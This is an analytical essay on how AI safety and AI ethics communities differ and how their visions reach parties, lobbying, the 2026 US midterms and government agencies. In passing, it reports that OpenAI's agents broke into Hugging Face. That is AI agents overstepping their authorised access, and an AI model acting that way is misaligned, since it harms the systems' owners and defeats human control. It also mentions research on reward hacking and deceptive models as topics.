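In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was driving the research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gives this argument some support. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, but the grant also funded a company that later led that race.

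### Forums, careers and conferences

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. It calls the community an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of establishing what is true. It identifies four practices that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

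A typical recruit to the AI safety community is a computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums that debate the future of humanity, and takes advice on which careers do the most good. She then takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. At each step, the people around her have treated extinction as the serious problem, though nobody has ordered her to study it instead of discrimination.

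Prizes work in a similar way. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to six essays that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. To its credit, the foundation was paying for challenges to its own beliefs. But it also chose the subject, so an essay arguing that data workers deserved the money more could not win.

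Some recipients did not share the donors' outlook. In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who took grants from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The grants bought them out of a semester's teaching, and they did not look into the philosophy behind the money. Funding can influence research in this more ordinary way, without converting anyone to the donors' views, because a professor with a free semester and a grant for safety research will probably write a safety paper.

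Safety researchers have also done much of their work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this let them avoid academia's problems but may have lost them some of its strengths. A forum post can reach the right readers within a day, while a journal article may take a year. But the readers who judge the post usually already believe that advanced AI is dangerous.

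The ethics community has its own problems with publishing venues. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf told Hendrix that critical papers about power in the AI industry had struggled to find a publisher because reviewers at computing conferences thought they were too negative about their community. Burrell and Metcalf gathered several into a special issue of *First Monday*, including Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper by Gebru and Torres. The contributors helped review one another's work. This was a reasonable response to hostile reviewers, but it has the same weakness as the safety forums, because sympathetic colleagues are less likely to question a shared assumption.

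### The politics of effective altruists and rationalists

Most effective altruists are on the left, although people often associate the safety community with Silicon Valley libertarianism. In the movement's 2024 survey, 70 percent of respondents identified as left or centre left, 12 percent as centre, 7 percent as libertarian and under 5 percent as right. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents rated AI risks and global poverty as the highest priorities, and that the most committed members rated AI risks higher than others did.

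Respondents chose to take part, which may distort these figures. The organisers could not match most 2022 respondents to a 2024 response, including 85 percent of those on the right or centre right and 75 percent of those on the left or centre left. But the right-leaning group began with only 79 people, so its losses hardly change the overall figures.

Rationalists seem to be more libertarian than effective altruists, though the two groups overlap heavily. In a 2014 survey of readers of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, about a quarter called themselves libertarians, about two-thirds called themselves liberals or social democrats, and few were conservatives. That survey is old, and many of the forum's readers have never worked on AI. There is even less evidence about alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) drew on only about 375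 volunteers, including effective altruists who do other work.

These results make it hard to explain the divide between AI safety and AI ethics as one between right and left, because AI ethics researchers are probably left of centre too. The two groups may still differ politically in ways that a left–right question misses. For example, someone who wants to reduce suffering by directing philanthropy more cleverly and someone who thinks billionaires should not have so much to give away can both describe themselves as left of centre.

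### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between the two fields by looking at who publishes together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact", then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The two fields were almost equal in size, and only 9.5 percent of the papers matched keywords from both lists.

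The study's main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people in the same category. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1 percent. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the same figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher than either group's because each collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' figures but is counted only once overall. The three figures are consistent with a split in which, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each.

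If people in such a network chose partners at random, about 51 percent of collaborations would still be between members of the same group, so the 83 percent figure should be compared with that baseline. Part of the gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors according to their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes them more likely to get the same label. They tested their result against chance by comparing the real network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the links. Both changes remove this built-in similarity, so the test cannot show how much of the gap the similarity explains.

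The categories are also less distinct than the word "divide" suggests. Fifty-one percent of the repeat authors had matched keywords from both lists. The safety list includes "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "testing", which many engineers study without any interest in the risk of human extinction.

Roytburg and Miller then traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. They write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, although their detailed results count authors instead. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the chains, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the field labels. A few prolific people provide most of the connections in most research networks, so nearly all of this concentration would exist without any divide between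 the fields.

A chain of co-authors no more than five steps long connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. Such chains connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to the safety community than to one another. They look more like many small groups spread over several disciplines than like a rival camp.

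None of this shows that the divide has a political cause. Researchers write papers with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues. A computer scientist who studies reward hacking and a sociologist who studies welfare algorithms trained in different departments and apply to different funders, so they would seldom write together even if they voted the same way. To isolate the effect of politics, someone would have to record researchers' political views and test whether they predicted collaboration within a department. Measuring the gap between two fields with no political quarrel, such as computer vision and cryptography, would also help. Roytburg and Miller did neither, and they describe the barriers as more social and institutional than intellectual.

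### What worries AI researchers most

Most people who work on AI belong to neither community. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. The respondents were optimistic, and 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. The table gives nine of them.

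| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | 10.6% |
| **Misuse** | 9.9% |
| **Misinformation** | 8.8% |
| **Jobs** | 7.1% |
| **Bias** | 4.5% |
| **Alignment and control** | 4.0% |
| **Privacy** | 4.0% |
| **Concentration of power** | 3.9% |
| **Existential risk** | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to the safety community's focus on long-term risk. The figure is good evidence that extinction does not dominate the thoughts of ordinary AI researchers, though newspaper coverage might suggest that it does. But respondents could give only one answer, so the results show only what worried each of them most. If every respondent had feared misinformation most and extinction almost as much, extinction would have scored zero. With fifty categories, nearly every worry also looks minor. Bias, for example, reached only 4.5 percent, but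 few people would conclude that AI researchers are indifferent to it.

The totals also depend on how the coders defined their categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, "advanced AI", unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to 12 percent, while bias, inequality, privacy and concentrated power add up to 16 percent. Both totals would be somewhat lower if some answers fell under more than one heading. By this count, the safety community's concerns are slightly less common than the ethics community's.

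A different survey question gives a very different impression. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 77 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can agree with that and still name misinformation as a greater worry, so the two results are compatible, but campaigners on either side can cite whichever figure suits them.

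The response rate is a smaller problem than it appears. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3 percent of those invited. If people whose greatest fear is extinction were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6 percent, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 1.7 percent, which is a small minority in either case.

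The survey's date matters more, because it ran in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers who thought of AI as a text generator that tends to make things up may have changed their minds since. Their worries already depended on what they expected the technology to become. About 5 percent of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The sceptics were five times as likely to worry most about hype. Women were also twice as likely as men to name bias (8 percent compared with 4 percent).

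### Scientists' politics and their reasons

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) reports a survey of about 2,200 American scientists who had published on AI. On scales from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative), they placed themselves at an average of 2.6 on economic issues and 2.2 on social issues. They also rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects.

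Conservative scientists expected more benefit and less harm. Bao sorted the respondents into five groups by their pattern of answers, and the 21 percent who saw high risks and modest benefits were the most liberal. But the effects were small. Other things being equal, scientists at the conservative end of both measures of ideology rated the risks about three-quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale than those at the liberal end of both. Ideology, respect for scientific authority and belief in science together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in perceived risk. How closely scientists followed political news was a better predictor than either measure of ideology.

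The size of each group seems to depend a good deal on how the analysts draw the boundaries. In a later article by Bao and two colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, the share of sceptical scientists was 9.5 percent instead of 21 percent. The share among the public was 25.3 percent, and scientists were still far more likely than the public to be purely positive.

Bao analysed the risks of inequality, excessive power for some people, threats to liberty and job losses. Liberal scientists were more worried about these risks, a finding similar to what British voters told Sippy and colleagues. The finding does not show whether liberal scientists are also more afraid of losing control of AI.

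Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied that fear more directly. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a series of interviews with technologists and others. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. Koçak and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met.

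The two sides differed on existential risk mainly over forecasts and causes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile systems, the way a filter blocks spam, and thinks countermeasures always follow new technology. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, thinks permanent control would require software that runs without errors for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. Values mattered more when guests discussed AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute evidence that such companions reduce loneliness, but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner is the same kind of good as human company.

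This is evidence against the idea that people who dismiss existential risk simply care less about humanity's future. It is weaker evidence against a political explanation. Speakers often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5 percent of the value premises, compared with 9 percent of the factual ones. More fundamentally, if cultural theory is right, a libertarian who dislikes regulation may come to expect countermeasures to appear without it, and a transcript would contain only the expectation. Koçak and colleagues accept that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

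Field offers an explanation based on what people know. His respondents fell roughly into people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who expect it to become an uncontrollable agent. Sixty-three percent knew next to nothing about "instrumental convergence", the term for MIRI's point that more resources help with almost any goal. Those who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Field suggests that better teaching would help, but fear may instead lead to knowledge, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about alignment. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the same fellowship.

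### Does existential risk crowd out present harm?

Many AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction diverts attention from people whom AI is already harming. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* agreed, urging people to stop talking about doomsday "when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* criticises. Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Talk of extinction could divert public concern, money or lawmakers' time, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

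Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about present harms. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, or to a control group that read none. Everyone then rated AI's capacity to cause catastrophe or present harm, or how likely and how serious such outcomes would be.

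The frightening headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harm. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harm, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

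One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. When they repeated the measurement with a larger sample of 4,800 new people, they found a slight rise instead, too small to distinguish from zero, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

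The experiments come close to settling the question for public concern. Random assignment rules out the explanation that anxious people sought out alarming news, and the experiments were large enough to detect a substantial distraction effect. They could still have missed one that builds up over years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

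A funder cannot spend the same dollar twice, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger as extremely serious. Whether grants for AI safety take money from AI ethics depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Effective altruists would often have paid for malaria nets or animal welfare. Taillandier and colleagues describe this competition, so the people who lose most from the turn to existential risk may be poor people in countries with malaria rather than data workers or loan applicants.

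Grants to ethics organisations do not appear to have collapsed either. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year under its 2021 grant to $550,000 a year under the one it made in August 2023, a few months after extinction became front-page news. We cannot know whether it would have risen further without that news. The two communities probably compete harder for public research funding, since both apply to the same agencies. The same is probably true of researchers, since a doctoral student who spends five years on deceptive models cannot spend that time on welfare algorithms.

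Lawmakers' time is also limited, and some organisations spend heavily to win it. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits close to effective altruism put $10 million a year into congressional fellowships, which place staff in legislators' offices. A committee that holds an afternoon hearing on superintelligence could have spent that time on tenant screening. But without an alarming scenario, the committee might have discussed farm subsidies instead of AI.

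Evidence from late 2023 is mixed on whether concern about catastrophic AI risks displaced concern about harms such as bias. President Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as the most powerful models. At the British summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, although the organisers said other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. To find out, researchers would need to compare what committees worked on before and after the spring of 2023, and to separate the effect of extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT, which had made legislators more interested in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

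## How visions reach parties, elections and agencies

Visions of safe AI reach policymakers in several ways besides committee hearings. Parties take them up in speeches, lobbyists press them on officials, donors help elect candidates who share them, and ministers write them into agencies' remits. The best evidence concerns parties. For lobbying, elections and agencies, it is usually clear what people wanted and what happened next, but much less clear whether one caused the other.

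### Speeches in 33 parliaments

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that contained terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted governments to do. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model. A human coder read 538 of the speeches and agreed with the model in 97.8 percent of cases about whether they concerned AI and work.

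Politicians rarely discuss AI, but they are doing so more often. The share of speeches in these parliaments that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. Among those speeches, the share that concerned work rose from 18 to 34 percent, so speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent of all speeches.

Parties raised the subject about equally often but described it very differently. The percentages in the table cover speeches with a clear diagnosis, and one speech could count as both threat and opportunity.

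| Party family | AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| **Radical left** | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| **Greens** | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and support for adoption, about equally |
| **Social democrats** | Threat and opportunity about equally | Support for adoption |
| **Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right** | Opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, threat in about a third | Support for adoption |

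This is close to what the cultural theory of risk predicts. Parties that want to restrain employers see a danger that would justify restraint, while parties friendly to business mostly see a benefit. The split is also much sharper than among American voters, whose party affiliation barely predicted their worry about AI in 2024. Politicians have to defend a consistent programme, which may explain some of the difference.

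Radical-right parties talk about AI much as conservatives do, in terms of competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for these parties. Bannon's attacks on technology oligarchs are unusual for the radical right.

Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2 percent of the responses in the speeches, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Only 2.3 percent involved compensation for workers who lose their jobs, such as unemployment insurance, shorter hours or a basic income, although political scientists had mostly expected parties to argue about how to compensate them. The largest part of the support for adoption concerned economic growth and national investment, and much of the rest concerned the state's own use of AI. Such support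 is therefore not the same as a libertarian vision. A politician who wants a ministry to pay for data centres, for example, is closer to nationalism than to libertarianism.

The categories are broad, and some hide disagreement. About 15 percent of the "threat" material was about falling behind in the AI economy, a fear that leads to faster adoption. Within "regulation and restriction", 36 percent was about copyright and the creative industries, 24 percent was about rules meant to be compatible with innovation, and only 13 percent was about algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight. A speaker who wanted royalties for musicians and one who wanted a moratorium on AI at work could therefore fall into the same category.

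Holding office also seems to change what politicians say. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to support its adoption, even after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. The researchers think ideology matters more than being in office, but they could not measure how entering government changes a party's views. The study covers only speeches about work, not catastrophic risk.

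### American lawmakers

AI policy became partisan in the White House before it did in Congress. President Trump reversed President Biden's approach within days of taking office, but legislators have divided less clearly along party lines. In May 2025 the Republican-controlled House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

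That vote overstates the agreement, because a compromise had just collapsed and even the provision's main supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. But it showed that many Republicans would defend a state's right to regulate AI against their president's wishes. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Republican-led Texas and Utah have such laws, as do Democratic-led California and New York.

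The states' own studies of AI somewhat resemble the parliamentary speeches. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that they consistently emphasized benefits more than risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and in general terms. *Regulating AI* does not compare Democratic with Republican states, but it cites earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. A legislature's expertise may therefore matter as well as which party controls it, although legislators who already want to regulate AI are also more likely to set up a committee.

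The strongest evidence of a party divide among American officials is still the survey by Hatz and colleagues, in which Democrats supported nearly every policy more than Republicans did. To find out whether the divide has widened, researchers would need to compare roll-call votes on AI bills over several years with votes on other subjects. The Senate's 99–1 vote would look like consensus in such a study, so researchers would also need to count the bills that leaders never brought to a vote.

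### What lobbyists asked for in 2025

Lobbying usually happens in private, but in February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it later published the answers. The think tank IFP built a searchable database of them and counted 10,068. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used close reading and computer text analysis to compare what different groups wanted. Companies and investors broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though they disagreed with one another on much else. Civil society organisations stressed risk mitigation, trust and accountability.

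OpenAI asked the government for stronger export controls on China and easier exports to democratic countries, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, and OpenAI and Google asked it to treat training on copyrighted work as fair use. Biometric Update quotes the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, asking for standards that were "voluntary, harmonized, flexible". GovTech reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, wanted attention to algorithmic fairness and the protection of rights. The table compares these requests with the plan the White House published in July.

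| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Tighter export controls on China, easier exports to allies** | OpenAI | Both |
| **Relief from state AI laws** | OpenAI | Less federal money for states with burdensome rules, but no ban on the rules |
| **Voluntary standards** | Business Roundtable | Guidance and testing, with no new general duties for developers |
| **Fair use of copyrighted work** | OpenAI, Google | Nothing, though Trump supported the idea in a speech that day |
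| **Algorithmic fairness** | Center for AI and Digital Policy | An instruction to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk framework |

Industry clearly got more of what it wanted, but that is poor evidence of influence. Trump ordered officials to pursue "global AI dominance" in January, before any comments arrived, so companies may have been asking for what the government already intended to do. On data centres, officials went further than the commenters suggested. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that officials planned to speed up permits partly by reducing environmental regulation. The AI safety community also got some of what it wanted, since the plan called for research on interpretability and control and for screening customers who order synthetic DNA. It probably helped that those measures fit a national security agenda.

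Better evidence does not seem to win such contests by itself. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) compared the sources that different groups cite when they comment on AI rules, and found that civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many as businesses did, and more of every type. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same businesses, cited more legal and government sources than individual firms did. A company can therefore send a short comment and leave the detailed case to its association.

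People who respond to consultations are also not a typical sample of the public. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines consultations in three countries and argues that policymakers do not really listen to citizens' concerns. It reports that in an Australian consultation, individuals sent 161 responses and firms sent 106. A well-organised campaign can make a minority look large if officials count responses, but if they weigh responses by expertise, they will mostly hear from companies and professional advocates.

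### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

Donors who could not get the law they wanted from the existing Congress tried to influence who would be elected to the next Congress. Three groups of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, were active in the November 2026 midterms. Their aims fairly closely resemble the libertarian, technocratic and egalitarian visions.

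| Network | Main supporters | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws |
| **Public First** | Anthropic ($40 million to a related non-profit), Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding safeguards for advanced AI, with support in both parties |
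| **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates |

The table follows *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, an advocacy group. News reports based on campaign filings agree with most of it, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds the important qualification that Anthropic gave its money on condition that the non-profit would not spend it on elections. Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million.

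Leading the Future's programme only partly fits the libertarian vision. A federal law that overrides state laws concentrates rule-making power, which people who want power dispersed would normally oppose. Companies prefer such a law because complying with one set of rules is cheaper, and Andreessen can argue that one weak rulebook restricts people less than fifty strict ones.

Gage puts the total at $72.3 million, using a tracker that the news site Transformer runs on federal filings. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The trackers probably include different groups. Of Gage's total, $27.9 million came from the accelerationists, who want light regulation, and $44.4 million came from the other side. The accelerationists still had much more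 in reserve. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The federal trackers leave out some of this network's spending, such as its support for Byron Donalds, a Republican who ran for governor of Florida.

Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on the 474 House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). Even by the higher total, the AI groups accounted for only about 2 percent of that.

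### What the money bought

The two largest networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of the filings puts the combined sum slightly lower, at $21.3 million. By either count, more than a quarter of all the AI money went to this race. Bores lost, but the nomination went to another supporter of regulation, Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may still have frightened legislators elsewhere who were thinking of writing a similar law.

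In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The largest was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Gage's guide records spending of $3.2 million in filings and $4.8 million in press reports, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, but most of its Republican candidates lost. Gage credits the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all eleven of their targets. Both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the total was ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

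Voters were rejecting Republicans of every kind, so the results don't show that they rejected accelerationism. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, counts at least seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans and cites an NBC projection that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. If Democrats would have won 80 percent of competitive races that year without any AI money, three Republicans in such races would all lose about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.51), and nine would all lose about 13 percent of the time (0.8<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.13). These figures treat the races as independent, but a national wave moves their results together, which makes a clean sweep even more likely.

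Public First supported candidates from both parties for similar reasons, so their results are a rough test of whether voters chose on AI policy. If voters had, the group's Republicans should have done nearly as well as its Democrats. Gage names four Democrats who won and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Party evidently mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI. Better tests would compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began, or with results in similar districts where no AI group was active.

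Win rates can mislead even in ordinary years, because donors choose which races to enter. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, said it had backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI groups were similarly cautious, and by late October had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge. CNBC reported at one stage in the primaries that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, but most of the winners may well have won without the group's help.

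Money can also influence politicians without changing an election result. A member of Congress in a safe seat may take a donor's call, and one who fears a well-funded opponent may never introduce a bill. In Florida, both networks backed Donalds. Leading the Future had funded a group that supported him, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports. It is unlikely that both expected him to adopt their policy, but each could hope that he would listen.

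Voters also may not have known what the advertisements were for. During the primaries, the groups' advertisements rarely mentioned AI and concentrated on subjects such as immigration and health care, according to the political newsletter Political Bytes (2026). A donor can gain an ally's vote in Congress this way without persuading anyone about AI. White describes an exception in Kansas, where the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported also lost.

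### Votes against data centres

Voters had a more direct say through 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. They went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost twenty of the measures were in Ohio. The measures varied in severity. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on large operators that seek tax breaks.

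These results are harder to attribute to the Democratic wave, since the measures carried no party label and also passed in conservative towns. They also do not measure national opinion. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have organised against a particular project, so towns that welcome data centres are less likely to hold a vote.

It is less certain what the votes mean for visions of AI. Residents complain mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, and they might object just as strongly to an aluminium smelter. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still vote against a data centre. But egalitarians have long argued that communities should be able to refuse AI infrastructure, and in March 2026 Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centres. Voters who already had practical reasons to oppose a data centre could use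 these arguments.

Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the report that Merchant quotes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The pollsters combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about superintelligence and how many about their electricity bills.

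### Safety institutes under new names

Governments can also change which risks receive attention by rewriting an agency's remit, which is much faster than passing a law. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the 2023 summit and renamed them in 2025.

In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had previously studied harm to society more broadly, so the change narrowed its coverage of the ethics community's concerns. It kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and a few months later launched a fund for alignment research.

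In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed his department's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers. They would also look for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence in foreign AI, and resist what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. By September they had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which they found less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's claims. The findings may be useful, but the new mandate plainly influenced the choice of subject.

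*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its scientific partners, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The word "safety" disappeared, but much of the AI safety community's agenda survived because officials could describe it as security, which they could not do with work on fairness. An egalitarian could reasonably see this as evidence that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harm, though in these two cases ministers made the choice deliberately, and nothing about catastrophic risk required it.

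The British change is also harder to explain by ideology, because a Labour government made it and social democrats usually show more concern about discrimination than American Republicans do. Chueri and Törnberg's results suggest one reason, since social democrats lean towards adopting AI and parties in office lean further that way. Ministers may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. They announced the new name three days after Vice President Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI at the Paris summit, where Britain did not sign the joint declaration.

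### The "woke AI" order

Trump gave "bias" a different political meaning in July 2025, when he signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on the day the Action Plan appeared. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and cites, among other examples, an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures.

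Egalitarian researchers and the drafters of this order both say they oppose bias, but they would test for different things. Buolamwini and Gebru measured whether a program made more mistakes about darker-skinned women. An official enforcing the order would ask whether a chatbot favours one side of a political argument. A model could pass either test and fail the other. A developer who corrects the mistakes about darker-skinned women by adding pictures of them to the training data might worry about appearing to promote diversity.

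Neutrality is also hard to define. If someone asks whether abortion is wrong, a model can summarise both sides, but people will disagree about which arguments belong in the summary. A libertarian might think the government should not judge political opinions at all, even as a customer. The order's supporters can reply that taxpayers should not have to pay for a slanted product, and that companies remain free to sell whatever they like to everyone else. But developers prefer to maintain one model for all their customers, so a purchasing rule could influence what the public receives. Researchers could study whether it has done so by asking successive versions of a model the same political questions.

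### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not just AI that far exceeds human ability. The same day, the administration ordered agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

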